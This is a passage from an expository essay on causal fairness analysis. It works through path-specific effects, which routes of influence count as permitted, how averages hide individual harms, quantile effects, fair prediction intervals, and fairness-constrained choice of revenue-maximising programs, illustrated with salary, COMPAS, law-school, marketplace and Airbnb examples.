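The spurious effect appears there as −$1,675. Under the formula above, this would raise the total gap to about $16,800. The parts come close to $14,000 only if differences in age, race and nationality narrow the gap, so the printed sign seems to be wrong. Kohankhaki and colleagues have a similar inconsistency. They print the formula with its minus signs, but their figures match the observed gaps only when added.

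### Which routes to permit

Path-specific fairness requires the protected attribute's effects along some routes to be zero and allows effects along the others. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) follows a 2018 proposal by Nabi and Shpitser, in which ethical standards and context determine which routes are impermissible. To calculate the effect along an impermissible route, the analyst switches the protected attribute only where it acts along that route. If the only impermissible route runs through job grade, the analyst gives the women the grades they would have had as men, but the firm still pays them as women.

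Discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a practice which looks neutral harms a protected group, but the law may allow the practice if the business needs it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, express this defence in causal terms. Their business necessity set contains the routes that a decision-maker may justify. They then test an algorithm's prediction Ŷ of an outcome Y one route at a time:

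- If the route is outside the set, its effect on Ŷ must be zero.
- If the route is in the set, its effect on Ŷ must equal its effect on Y.

The second condition is new. Earlier work on path-specific fairness put no limit on permitted routes, so an algorithm could exaggerate a permitted difference. For an algorithm that predicts salaries at the firm above, the choice of set determines how large a gap the predictions must have:

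| Parts in the business necessity set | Required gap, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Indirect | 4 |
| Spurious | 5 |
| Indirect and spurious | 9 |
| All three | 11 |

Permitting no routes leads to demographic parity. Plečko and Bareinboim connect permitting all routes to calibration, which means that people with the same prediction have equal average outcomes across groups. The two standards conflict whenever the groups' outcomes differ, and in this framework the conflict becomes a choice about which routes to permit.

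The second condition suits a forecast better than a pay policy. If the firm used the algorithm to set salaries, Y would be the firm's own past pay, and the algorithm would have to preserve the $4,000 difference that the firm's grades now produce. A policy that cut this difference to $3,000 would fail the condition. This requirement seems too strict, because someone can accept pay by grade without thinking the firm must keep the present difference. For pay, it makes more sense to require only that the forbidden parts together stay below the fairness threshold ε.

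Plečko and Bareinboim tried their test on the COMPAS risk scores. They imagined a court that permitted differences due to age and sex, which they treated as confounders, but no direct or indirect effect of race. The figures below are percentage points by which each part raises the rate for non-white defendants compared with white ones:

| Part | Actual reoffending | COMPAS | Their adjusted predictor |
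|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (forbidden) | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect (forbidden) | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious (permitted) | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS failed on the direct and indirect parts, while the adjusted predictor passed on all three. Even a court that permitted the indirect part might have objected to COMPAS, because its indirect part was 7.7 points, compared with 5.1 in actual reoffending. The passes are weaker evidence than the failures, as with any test of whether a difference is zero. These results also depend on the graph. Under the one that Rho and colleagues inferred, both the direct and indirect parts for COMPAS would be zero.

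The indirect or spurious part of a gap can also include both permitted and forbidden influences. In a hypothetical case in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a judge allows predictions to use age, earlier offences and the degree of the charge, but not sex or juvenile offences. The analyst then has to divide the indirect part by mediator and the spurious part by confounder. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen résumés, divides the indirect part into effects through job-relevant qualifications and effects through stand-ins for group membership. Each kind of mediator may affect the other, so the study averages over the order in which they change.

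### Job grades from biased promotion

Most people think a firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff. If an analyst therefore permits the route through grade, only the $2,000 direct part counts against the firm. But suppose that $3,000 of the $4,000 indirect part arises because managers promote men over equally qualified women, and the other $1,000 because men arrive with more technical training, which the firm considers in promotions. By permitting the whole route through grade, the analyst also excuses the $3,000 that comes from biased promotions.

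*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives a rule that can separate acceptable routes from unacceptable ones. The paper is about AI-written text, such as invented profiles of job applicants, but the rule works for any causal graph. The analyst lists the acceptable variables, and a route is acceptable if it passes through at least one of them. In the paper's example, only education is listed. An effect of sex on salary is then acceptable if it passes through education, even if education acts through employment, but not if it passes through employment alone.

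At the firm, the analyst should list training instead of grade. The rule then permits the path sex → training → grade → salary and forbids the path sex → grade → salary. The forbidden parts total $5,000, with $2,000 from the direct part and $3,000 from biased promotion.

Okanović and colleagues also give a condition under which an analyst can calculate the permitted effects. If a variable is on the list, every cause of it that sex affects must be on the list too. An analyst who lists grade must therefore also list training, and managers' performance ratings if those affect promotion. This makes the analyst examine what determines grade, but it does not guard against biased promotion, because a list of training and grade meets the condition and still permits the path sex → grade → salary.

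Listing training may not solve the problem, because if the firm provides the training and its managers mostly send men, the training is biased too. Sometimes the graph is not enough to decide what is acceptable. *Causal Fairness Analysis* describes a profession that women tend to leave early, so that female applicants are younger. This might be acceptable if they leave willingly, but not if bad treatment drives them out. The graph and the three effects could be identical in both cases, so the analyst would need to know why the women left.

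Biased promotion also makes the direct part harder to estimate. If women need more ability than men to reach the same grade, the women in each grade will be more able on average than the men. If ability is unrecorded and this difference is worth $1,500 in pay, the women in each grade would earn an average of $1,500 more than the men if they were paid as men. The estimated direct part is therefore $500 instead of $2,000, and the other $1,500 is counted in the indirect part. An analyst who treated grade as a permitted reason for pay differences would find almost no unfairness at the firm, partly because its promotions were biased.

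A firm that cannot undo past promotions might pay women a supplement. Zhang and Bareinboim use their formula to limit such remedies, borrowing the legal idea that affirmative action must be "narrowly tailored". Suppose the firm ends the $2,000 advantage for men, leaving a gap of $9,000. By their definition, a supplement for women is narrowly tailored up to $9,000, which would make average pay equal. But a $9,000 supplement would bring ζ for the women to −$5,000, because it would also cover the difference due to age. A supplement of $4,000 would bring ζ to zero, and one of $3,000 would offset only the biased promotions.

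### Who decides which routes count

The formula puts unfairness at this firm at $2,000, $5,000 or $6,000, depending on whether the analyst permits grade, permits only training or forbids every effect of sex. Choosing among these is a moral judgement that the arithmetic can't settle. Plečko and Bareinboim expect societal consensus and legal requirements to determine the business necessity set, and they call their own choice for COMPAS arbitrary.

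*Causal Fairness Analysis* replies that tying social norms to particular causal mechanisms makes the measurement of discrimination more transparent. This seems right, though limited. A firm and a union that disagree about ζ as a whole might agree on the size of each part and argue only about whether training is a fair basis for promotion. The same approach would let people argue separately about longer sentences that result from a prosecutor's choice of charge.

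However, some of the judgement stays hidden in the graph. If the firm's graph has no variable for training, nobody can use it to separate biased promotion from differences in training. The findings can also depend on the algorithm used to infer the graph. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares three such algorithms on the Adult census data. One of them produced several routes from sex to salary, which the paper classes as a model-dependent finding. And if schooling is part of race, no graph can separate direct from indirect effects.

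A firm that draws its own graph and chooses which routes to permit could therefore report a small forbidden part with every number correct. If the firm published the graph and the size of every part, including the permitted ones, readers who would forbid other routes could at least work out their own total.

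## What an average hides, and fairness of whole distributions

Dividing ζ into parts shows how a difference arises, but each part is still an average over the whole group. Even when ζ is zero, the effects on individuals can be large.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose half the women at a firm work in sales, where the managers favour men, and half in engineering, where the managers favour women. The women in sales earn $50,000 and would earn $54,000 as men. The women in engineering earn $54,000 and would earn $50,000 as men. (Nobody would change department.) Then

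ζ = 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = 0

even though sex affects every woman's pay. Looking at the full list of salaries doesn't help. Half the women earn $50,000 and half earn $54,000, and the list would look the same if they were men.

If the payroll doesn't record departments, an analyst can't tell how many women lose out, however much data there is. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes a website where half the visitors click with the old design and half click with the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the visitors start clicking and the other half stop. The paper proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, an analyst can calculate the exact share of people harmed only in special cases. Otherwise, an analyst can only calculate the smallest and largest shares that fit the data, and the paper gives formulas for both, including for continuous outcomes. At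 this firm, exactly half the women would earn more as men, but without department records an analyst could only place the share between zero and a half.

In real data, the range can be very wide. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates how many pawnshop borrowers would save money if they had to repay on a structured plan. At least 28% would, but the data are also compatible with more than 90%. The paper gets a single figure of around 90% by assuming that borrowers would keep their ranks, so that whoever has the highest costs without the plan would also have the highest costs with it. At the firm, the same assumption would imply that sex affects nobody's pay, even though it affects every woman's pay.

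### Equal averages with unequal spread

Another firm pays every man $50,000, but pays half its women $20,000 and the other half $80,000. Each woman would earn $50,000 as a man, so half the women would gain $30,000 and half would lose $30,000. ζ is still zero, because the women's average pay would stay at $50,000.

This time the problem is visible in the salaries, because the men all earn the same amount and the women do not. But ζ gives a dollar the same weight whoever receives it. The $30,000 probably matters more to someone living on $20,000 than to someone living on $80,000, so the gains and losses balance in money but not in welfare.

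If chance decides each year which women get the higher salary, even an individual woman's expected pay is the same as it would be if she were a man, but she bears a risk that no man at the firm bears.

### A few sellers who decide the mean

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 women sellers, of whom 990 earn $10,000 a year and ten earn $990,000. If they were men, the small sellers would earn 10% more and the large ones 10% less. The 990 gains of $1,000 balance the ten losses of $99,000, so ζ is zero, although 99% of the women earn less than they would as men.

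Real marketplaces are about this unequal. Marketplace Pulse's *Top 1.6% of Sellers Drive 50% of Amazon's 3P GMV* estimates that about 500,000 independent sellers on Amazon's US site sell $300 billion of goods a year, or $600,000 each on average. The smallest 80% average about $75,000, while 111 sellers account for a tenth of the total. If those 111 lost a tenth of their sales, the average over all 500,000 would fall by $6,000, though the other sellers had lost nothing.

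The opposite problem is that small sellers barely affect the mean. According to Marketplace Pulse's *On TikTok Shop, 1% of Sellers Drive 60% of GMV*, the bottom half of the US sellers it tracks on that platform have made about 0.1% of all sales. If they had sold nothing, the average would be only about 0.1% lower.

### Medians, logarithms and subgroups

Comparing medians would expose the disadvantage in the made-up marketplace. The women's median is $10,000 and would be $11,000 if they were men. But the medians would be the same whatever happened to the ten large sellers, who bring in half the revenue.

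A difference between medians is also easy to misread, because it may not be the difference for a typical person. Suppose three women earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000, and as men they would earn $50,000, $60,000 and $40,000 respectively. The median is $50,000 in both cases, but two of the three would earn $10,000 more as men. Medians can also be hard to estimate. The method in *Debiasing Functionals of Conditional Distributions* (2026) requires outcomes to be spread smoothly around the median. That condition fails at the firm that pays women either $20,000 or $80,000, where any figure between the two is a median.

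Logarithms turn differences in dollars into approximate percentages, so a 10% loss counts the same for a small seller as for a large one. In the made-up marketplace, the average difference in logarithms corresponds to women who would earn almost 10% more as men, while the average difference in dollars is zero. Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026) considered using logarithms for experiments at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, in *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*. They warn that an effect on the logarithm of revenue can have the opposite sign to the effect on revenue.

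Logarithms also don't work when some people earn nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Researchers often add one to each outcome first, but then the answer depends on the unit. If a woman sells nothing and would sell $100 of goods as a man, the difference in log(1 + Y) is 4.6 in dollars and 9.2 in cents. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, replicated economics papers that used a similar transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than its original size.

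Chen and Roth prove that when outcomes can be zero, no measure has all three of these properties:

- It is an average of individual effects.
- It does not depend on the unit.
- An analyst can calculate it without knowing how each person's two potential outcomes go together.

ζ lacks the second property. Dividing ζ by the group's actual mean removes the dependence on units, but the result is no longer an average of individual effects, and the largest sellers dominate it just as they dominate ζ.

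The remaining option is to calculate ζ separately for subgroups. At the firm with two departments, this gives $4,000 for sales and −$4,000 for engineering. But the analyst has to know which subgroups to look at and needs enough people in each, and much of the variation may remain within them. *The Sorted Effects Method* (Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo, 2015) estimated the gender wage gap in the United States for women with different characteristics. On average, women earned about 20% less than comparable men, but the gap ranged from 40% less to 6.5% more. When the estimates also allowed for unobserved characteristics, the gap ranged from 60% less to no difference for married women, and from 40% less to 20% more for women who had never married. These figures are not estimates of ζ, because the comparable men had similar jobs. The paper proposes sorting the estimated gaps from lowest to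 highest and reporting the whole curve, with a description of the people at each end. The women with the largest gaps tended to be married, lack a college degree, work in sales and have many years of potential experience.

Subgroups are also hard to choose. Pokharna and colleagues group users by what they spent before an experiment, so the experiment cannot affect who is in which group. Grouping sellers by past revenue doesn't give the same guarantee when the question is about sex, because sex may already have affected that revenue. Grouping by age avoids this problem, but it may not separate the women who gain from those who lose.

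### Counterfactual distributions

Instead of choosing one summary, an analyst can estimate the whole distribution of outcomes that a group would have had. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2009), in *Inference on Counterfactual Distributions*, combine the men's pay schedule with the women's characteristics. In the notation used here for groups s and s', the share of group s who would have had an outcome of at most y is

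F*(y) = Σₓ P(Y ≤ y | X = x, S = s') × P(X = x | S = s)

This is the formula for the counterfactual mean, with the probability of earning at most y in place of average earnings. One way to estimate it for women's salaries is as follows:

1. Choose a salary, such as $30,000, and fit a regression to the men that predicts from X whether a man earns that much or less.
2. Apply the regression to every woman and average the predicted probabilities. This estimates the share of the women who would earn $30,000 or less as men.
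3. Repeat for many other salaries to build up the whole distribution.

The quantile effect at rank τ is the difference between the counterfactual and actual distributions at that rank:

QE(τ) = Q*(τ) − Q(τ)

where Q(0.5) is the median, Q(0.9) is the outcome that 90% of people do not exceed, and so on. In the city and country example, 60% of group 2 earn $39,000 and 40% earn $55,000. As members of group 1, 60% would earn $40,000 and 40% would earn $60,000. The quantile effect is therefore $1,000 for the lower 60% of ranks and $5,000 for the rest. Averaged over all ranks, it comes to 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,600, which is ζ. This always holds, so quantile effects show how ζ is spread over the distribution.

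At the firm that pays women $20,000 or $80,000, the quantile effect is $30,000 in the lower half and −$30,000 in the upper half. In the made-up marketplace, it is $1,000 up to the 99th percentile and −$99,000 above it. But at the firm with two departments, it is zero at every rank, because quantile effects compare positions in two distributions rather than the same people in two situations.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the estimates are causal under the same assumptions about overlap and confounding as the counterfactual mean. Their example would not match ζ, because its X covers all the characteristics that affect wages, including mediators. They provide confidence bands for the whole curve at once, so an analyst can test whether there is a difference at any rank. Extreme ranks remain difficult to estimate. When they used quantile regression, a different way of estimating the distribution,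 they left out the top and bottom 1% of ranks, and a marketplace's largest sellers would be in the top 1%.

### Parity at each level of ability

Comparing distributions among people who share an underlying trait can reveal differences that cancel out in the overall distribution. In Generali Lince and colleagues' student example, the trait is ability, which they assume is unrelated to sex. Changing a student's sex in their model keeps ability fixed but draws new values for chance influences, such as a noisy neighbour who disrupts homework. The student's counterfactual prediction therefore has the same distribution as the predictions for students of the other sex with the same ability. If this distribution must also match the one for students of the student's own sex and ability, counterfactual fairness becomes demographic parity within each level of ability. This is compatible with Silva's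 position in the parity dispute, because that dispute is about parity over the whole population.

The rule for correcting an unfair predictor has three steps. Find the student's rank among students of the same sex and ability, look up the prediction at that rank for each sex, and average the two. In symbols,

fair prediction = w₀ Q₀(r | v) + w₁ Q₁(r | v)

where r is the student's rank, v is ability, Qₛ(r | v) is the prediction at that rank in group s, and wₛ is the group's share of the population. Suppose a program predicts marks of 50, 54 and 70 for three women of equal ability, and 60, 70 and 80 for three men of the same ability. With equal weights, the lowest woman and the lowest man both get 55, the middle pair get 62 and the top pair get 75. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that if the original predictor is the most accurate one possible, this rule gives the most accurate fair one.

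They also built a simulation in which overall parity does not produce counterfactual fairness. Ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Outcomes equal ability plus noise in the first group and noise minus ability in the second, so the groups average 0.5 and −0.5 and their distributions have the same shape. Lowering the first group's predictions by 0.5 and raising the second's by 0.5 makes the overall distributions identical. But among people with ability 0.9, the first group's predictions now average 0.4 and the second's −0.4, and at ability 0.1 these averages are swapped. The differences cancel over the whole range of ability, so ζ for the predictions is also zero.

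In the experiment, a method that enforced overall parity closed the overall gap but left 25% of the original counterfactual unfairness. The ranking rule removed essentially all of that unfairness, but its typical error was larger (0.59 compared with 0.49). A predictor that used only ability was also fair, but had an error of 0.64.

The bound on unfairness shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, because the method has to work within intervals of ability. With eight times as many students, the best number of intervals doubles. Each interval is then half as wide, which halves the error from mixing students of different abilities. Each also contains four times as many students, which halves the sampling error. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate. Some cases are easier, and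 in their simulated data unfairness was close to zero with about 2,000 people.

The relaxed version gives the original prediction a weight of √α. When α is 25%, the middle woman in the example gets 58, halfway between 54 and 62, and the added squared error is only a quarter of what full fairness would add. If the limit on unfairness is a fixed amount instead, the procedure has to estimate the original predictor's unfairness and allow a margin for sampling error. It isn't guaranteed to meet a limit smaller than that margin.

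### The law school data again

Generali Lince and colleagues tested the rule on the law school data, using only Black and white students and estimating ability with Kusner and colleagues' causal model. They compared the rule with a predictor that uses only ability, which Kusner and colleagues had proposed, and with the method that enforces overall parity. The figures below are relative to an unconstrained predictor, which would score 1 in every column.

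| Method | Typical error | Unfairness at equal ability | Overall parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 1.086 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Ranking within ability levels | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The ranking rule was nearly as accurate as the overall parity method and left about a tenth as much unfairness at equal ability. Overall parity still removed 91% of this unfairness, so the paper's claim that the method fails to reduce it is too harsh. Both measures of unfairness are squared distances, so the differences in predicted grades shrank less, to roughly 30% of their original size under overall parity and 10% under the ranking rule.

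The accuracy figures deserve some caution because the ability estimates used each student's first-year grades. The method is supposed to predict those grades, and no school has them when it admits a student.

The results also depend heavily on how the analyst estimates ability. With a neural network instead, the estimates included some of the effect of race. The ranking rule then counted part of the Black students' disadvantage as lower ability, and 77% of the overall parity gap remained. A network trained to keep its estimates unrelated to race reduced both measures to about 1%.

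Another test measured how much each student's prediction would change with their race. The average change was 0.136 for the ordinary predictor and 0.148 after the ranking rule, so the rule did not reduce it. A method by Zhou and colleagues that compares each student's two predictions directly brought the change to zero. Generali Lince and colleagues object that this method severely reduces accuracy, but its error was less than 2% larger than that of their ranking rule (1.057 compared with 1.038). Their rule draws new chance influences for the counterfactual student, so it guarantees equal distributions at each level of ability, but individual gains and losses within a level can still cancel out.

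### Fair prediction intervals

A single predicted grade doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. Conformal prediction adds an interval around it, using past errors to set the width so that, say, 90% of intervals contain the true grade. The interval can be unfair in the same way as the prediction. Suppose a program predicts 0.4 for a student if they are white and −0.4 if the same student were non-white, and 90% of past errors were below 1.4. The interval would run from −1.0 to 1.8 in the first case and from −1.8 to 1.0 in the second.

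*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) makes the two intervals identical without retraining the program. For each possible grade, the method averages the grade's distances from the two predictions. It does the same for past students to find the cutoff that covers 90% of them. The interval contains every grade whose average distance is within the cutoff. If the cutoff is 1.55, this student's interval runs from −1.55 to 1.55 regardless of race. The proof assumes that the causal model recovers each person's unobserved factors exactly.

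On the law school data, with intervals meant to cover 90% of students, the results were:

| Method | Share covered | Average length | Mismatch when race changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals | 90% | 2.85 | 0.41 |
| Both intervals merged into one | 94% | 3.57 | 0 |
| Averaged distances | 90% | 3.11 | 0 |
| Fair predictor, then ordinary intervals | 90% | 2.96 | 0 |

The mismatch is the length covered by only one of a student's two intervals, divided by the length covered by at least one. Adding noise to the counterfactuals raised the mismatch for averaged distances only to 0.03.

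In this dataset, starting with a fair predictor gave slightly shorter intervals than averaging distances. Averaging preserves the accuracy of the original predictions but also their unfairness. Changing a student's race still moved the prediction by 0.72 on average. If a school ranked applicants by the prediction alone, averaging would not make the ranking fairer.

### The case for the mean

The mean still has practical advantages. Multiplying ζ by the number of people gives a total. If ζ is $12,000 at a firm with 500 women, together they would earn $6 million more a year as men, and a court or a finance department needs that figure. Multiplying a difference in medians by 500 doesn't give that total. ζ is also in dollars or months, and its direct and indirect parts add up to ζ.

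The mean also requires fewer assumptions about individuals. The two causal models in Ana's example gave different answers for what she would earn as a man but the same average for women. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* makes a similar argument about Alzheimer's drugs. It considers the average difference between groups the most valid measure of a drug's effect, and argues that counting the patients who improved by some set amount is likely to mislead. It says the debate should be about whether the average difference is large enough to matter. This is a good reason not to claim individual effects that the data can't support, but some people may still be harmed when the average effect is zero.

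Comparing means also often takes less data than comparing medians or testing for parity at every level of ability. *Assessment of Median and Mean Survival Time in Cancer Clinical Trials* found that average survival up to a fixed time was more precise than median survival, so a trial comparing medians would need more patients.

This advantage disappears when a few people dominate the outcome. At ShareChat, the top 0.01% of users account for most of the variance in revenue. With 10% of the platform's traffic in an experiment, Pokharna and colleagues could reliably detect a change in average revenue only if it was larger than about 136% of the average. Grouping users by past spending lowered this threshold to about 10%, but they say it also made the result less sensitive to effects on the biggest spenders. They show experimenters the estimates both with and without grouping, because a disagreement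 in direction suggests that the effect is concentrated among those few users.

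## Revenue in online marketplaces

Large platforms such as ShareChat run experiments on revenue because they regularly choose between versions of their software. Gao and Feng study one such choice, in which an advertising marketplace wants the click-predicting program with the highest expected revenue among those that are ε-fair with respect to customers' sex. Each trial of a new program costs money, so the marketplace has to choose with a limited budget.

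### Finding the best fair program

Without the fairness condition, this is the problem of a gambler who has a fixed number of plays to find the slot machine with the highest average payout. In Gao and Feng's version, each machine is a program, and each play gives information about both revenue and ζ. Importance weighting lets a play of one program also give some information about the others. The marketplace may also pay to recruit volunteers of a given sex.

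Their algorithm, constraint successive rejection, discards programs in rounds. With outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, round l goes as follows:

1. Divide the round's trials among the programs so that the program that is hardest to measure gets estimates as precise as the budget allows.
2. Estimate each remaining program's expected revenue, and its ζ in both directions.
3. Count a program as fair if both estimates of ζ, plus or minus 3/2ˡ, lie between −ε and ε. If no program passes, go straight to the next round.
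4. Discard every program whose estimated revenue is more than 5/2ˡ below that of the best fair program. Also discard every program with a range for ζ that lies entirely outside ±ε.
5. Stop if only one program is left.

If no program has passed by the last round, the algorithm reports that none is fair.

Suppose ε is 0.10 and four programs have the values below. For simplicity, assume the estimates are exact and ζ is the same size in both directions.

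| Program | Expected revenue | ζ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | Discarded as unfair in round 6 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.03 | Passes in round 6, discarded in round 8 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.01 | Passes in round 6, but discarded for low revenue |
| D | 0.58 | 0.08 | Passes in round 8 and wins |

Nothing passes in the first five rounds because the margin is too wide. In round 6 the margin is 0.047, narrow enough to pass B and C and to reject A. D's range still crosses the threshold, so D stays in until the margin shrinks to 0.012.

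Gao and Feng prove that the probability of returning the wrong program falls exponentially with the number of trials, apart from a factor that grows very slowly. The rate depends on the smallest difference the algorithm must detect, which could be how much less a program earns than the best fair one, or how far a program's ζ is over the threshold. If that difference halves, the marketplace needs roughly four times as many trials for the same reliability. When every program is unfair, the probability that the algorithm reports this approaches one as the number of trials grows.

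The bound weights all mistakes equally, so choosing a fair program that earns slightly less than the best one counts the same as choosing a grossly unfair one.

### Simulated programs and a liver network

Gao and Feng tested constraint successive rejection on simulated data with 30 programs. They compared it with a two-stage method that uses half the trials to find the fair programs and the other half to find the best of those. The two-stage method can waste trials testing the fairness of a program that earns too little to win, whereas constraint successive rejection can discard that program based on its revenue alone. They tested two versions of each method, one using only the current round's data and the other also using data from earlier rounds.

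| Threshold | Programs that are fair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no real constraint) | 30 | Both methods easily find the best program if they keep earlier data |
| Loose | 22 | Successive rejection with earlier data makes the fewest errors |
| 0.03 | 9 | Every method is often wrong, but successive rejection with earlier data is clearly the best |

Performance also depends on how similar the programs are. When Gao and Feng made the programs less alike, so that data from one were less informative about the others, even their best version chose the wrong program about 85% of the time, compared with 97% for a random guess among 30 programs.

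A more realistic test used HEPAR-II, a causal network of 70 variables for diagnosing liver disorders. Sex was the protected attribute, and the outcome was whether a simulated patient had carcinoma. Ten randomly generated rules for how fibrosis depends on its causes stood in for the programs. With between 2,000 and 10,000 trials, both versions of successive rejection made fewer errors than the two-stage method. But the outcome is yes or no, so the threshold of 0.2 allowed the probability of carcinoma to differ by up to 20 percentage points between the sexes. Each case of carcinoma counted as a reward of 1, so the best program was the one with the highest carcinoma rate among those that met the fairness threshold. This is a reasonable test of the statistics, but it has little to do with revenue.

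None of the experiments used marketplace revenue, which would be much harder. If the largest possible sale is $200, a threshold of $0.10 a visit is only 0.0005 on the scale from 0 to 1. No program could pass before round 13, and the bound would call for thousands of times as many trials as a threshold of 0.03. (The bound is a worst case, so a real marketplace might need fewer.)

### What a threshold costs

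Suppose the marketplace knows every average exactly and only has to choose among three programs for sellers in two categories. The sellers are equally divided between men and women, and, as before, there is no confounding.

| Program | Men, per visit | Women, per visit | ζ for women | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.60 | $1.30 | $0.30 | $1.45 |
| 2 | $1.42 | $1.36 | $0.06 | $1.39 |
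| 3 | $1.10 | $1.10 | $0 | $1.10 |

With ε at $0.10, programs 2 and 3 pass, and the marketplace picks program 2 because it earns more. Compared with program 1, women gain $0.06 a visit and men lose $0.18. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is an improvement. Someone who values a woman's dollar more than three times as much as a man's would say it is.

With ε at $0.05, only program 3 passes. Both groups earn less under it than under program 1, men by $0.50 a visit and women by $0.20. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. For a woman with 20,000 visits a year, moving from program 2 to program 3 removes a disadvantage of $1,200 but costs her $5,200. No weighting of men's and women's dollars would favour program 3, so the only argument for it is that equality matters in itself.

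Part of the damage comes from having only three programs to choose from. The marketplace could randomly send 80% of visits through program 2 and the rest through program 3. Men would then average $1.356 and women $1.308, so ζ would be $0.048 and the mixture would pass. Women would earn slightly more than under program 1 and much more than under program 3 alone. Gao and Feng's algorithm chooses a single program from a fixed list, so it would find this mixture only if the list included it.

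A marketplace could also require that no program leave the disadvantaged group worse off than it is now. This would rule out program 3 but still allow the mixture.

### Policies that everyone would want to replace

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about the drawbacks of causal fairness. Its main example is a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants and sees only their race and test score. Everyone with a stake in the college wants more graduates. They differ only in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from an underrepresented group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that all of them prefer.

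For people with such preferences, the efficient policies admit everyone above a certain score, with a separate cutoff for each group. By the theorem, for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness exactly is strongly Pareto dominated. ("Almost every" has its mathematical sense here, in which almost every number is not a whole number.) The same holds for path-specific fairness and for two definitions that compare applicants by how they would fare if admitted.

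In the college example, counterfactual fairness forces the college to admit people by lottery. The argument is short:

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission, say 60%.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires this to equal the average chance of all the people this applicant might have been in the other group.
3. Nobody's chance is above 60%, so the average can be 60% only if every one of those people has a chance of exactly 60%.
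4. If the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, then everyone in that group has a 60% chance.
5. Every remaining applicant's chance must equal an average over that group too, so it is also 60%.

In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the college could have had both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group than it did under the lottery.

The fourth step depends on how race affects scores. If belonging to one group lowered every member's score by the same amount, the college could lower that group's cutoff by that amount and satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues grant this exception but think such uniform effects are rare. They also consider adding a variable that race does not affect, such as age. The college could use it, but only by admitting people on age alone and ignoring their test scores.

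The theorem does not carry over directly to ζ. It covers yes-or-no decisions, exact fairness and people whose outcomes do not affect one another. More importantly, for definitions like counterfactual fairness it assumes that fairness must hold separately within at least two kinds of applicant, whereas ζ is a single average over a whole group. If the college chose its two cutoffs so that the same share of each group got in, and there were no confounding, ζ for admission would be zero. If the underrepresented group would otherwise have had a lower admission rate, the policy would also be efficient, because the college could get more graduates only by admitting fewer students from that group. The group-level standard can therefore require a much smaller sacrifice than the individual one, provided the college may use race directly, which the law may forbid. The levelling down in the seller example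 came from the short list of programs, not from this theorem.

Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, accept the theorem and propose a different measure. They argue that an algorithm can be unfair only through the effects of its own decisions. Their "no-worse-off" measure therefore compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate it would have had if the college did not exist. A range of efficient policies satisfies this measure perfectly. It also doesn't require imagining a different race, because only the decision changes, and companies can often randomise decisions in an experiment. However, the measure takes the starting point as given, so a marketplace where women earn less for reasons other than the algorithm's decisions could pass without narrowing the difference at all.

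Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and include the preference for diversity in the goal. The college would then maximise the number of graduates plus a bonus for each student from the underrepresented group. It would still have to estimate the effects of its decisions and choose the size of the bonus. This approach seems right for people who value fairness for its results. But the theorem covers only preferences about who gets in. The stakeholders whose agreement it assumes do not include people who think that race should not affect a person's chances, whatever the results.

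### Airbnb's pricing tool

Airbnb offers its hosts a free tool that sets their nightly prices automatically. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?*, studied how the tool affected the revenue of Black and white hosts. The data cover 9,396 properties in 324 zip codes between July 2015 and August 2017 (Carnegie Mellon University, 2021). Tech Brew (2021) reports that the researchers inferred race from profile photos and had originally wanted to know only whether an algorithm could price a property better than its host.

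Hosts chose whether to use the tool, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would be misleading. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in revenue among hosts who adopted the tool and subtracts the change among those who did not. This removes the effect of anything that affects all hosts equally, such as a busy summer. The method assumes that, without the tool, revenue in both groups would have followed the same trend.

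Before the tool existed, white hosts earned $12.16 more a day than Black hosts with similar properties in similar places. Hosts who adopted it charged 5.7% less on average but earned 8.6% more, so they must have rented out about 15% more nights. The Rotman School of Management, where Mehta teaches, reports gains of $13.92 a night for Black hosts and $5.22 for white hosts. Among adopters, the gap between white and Black hosts' earnings fell by 71.3%.

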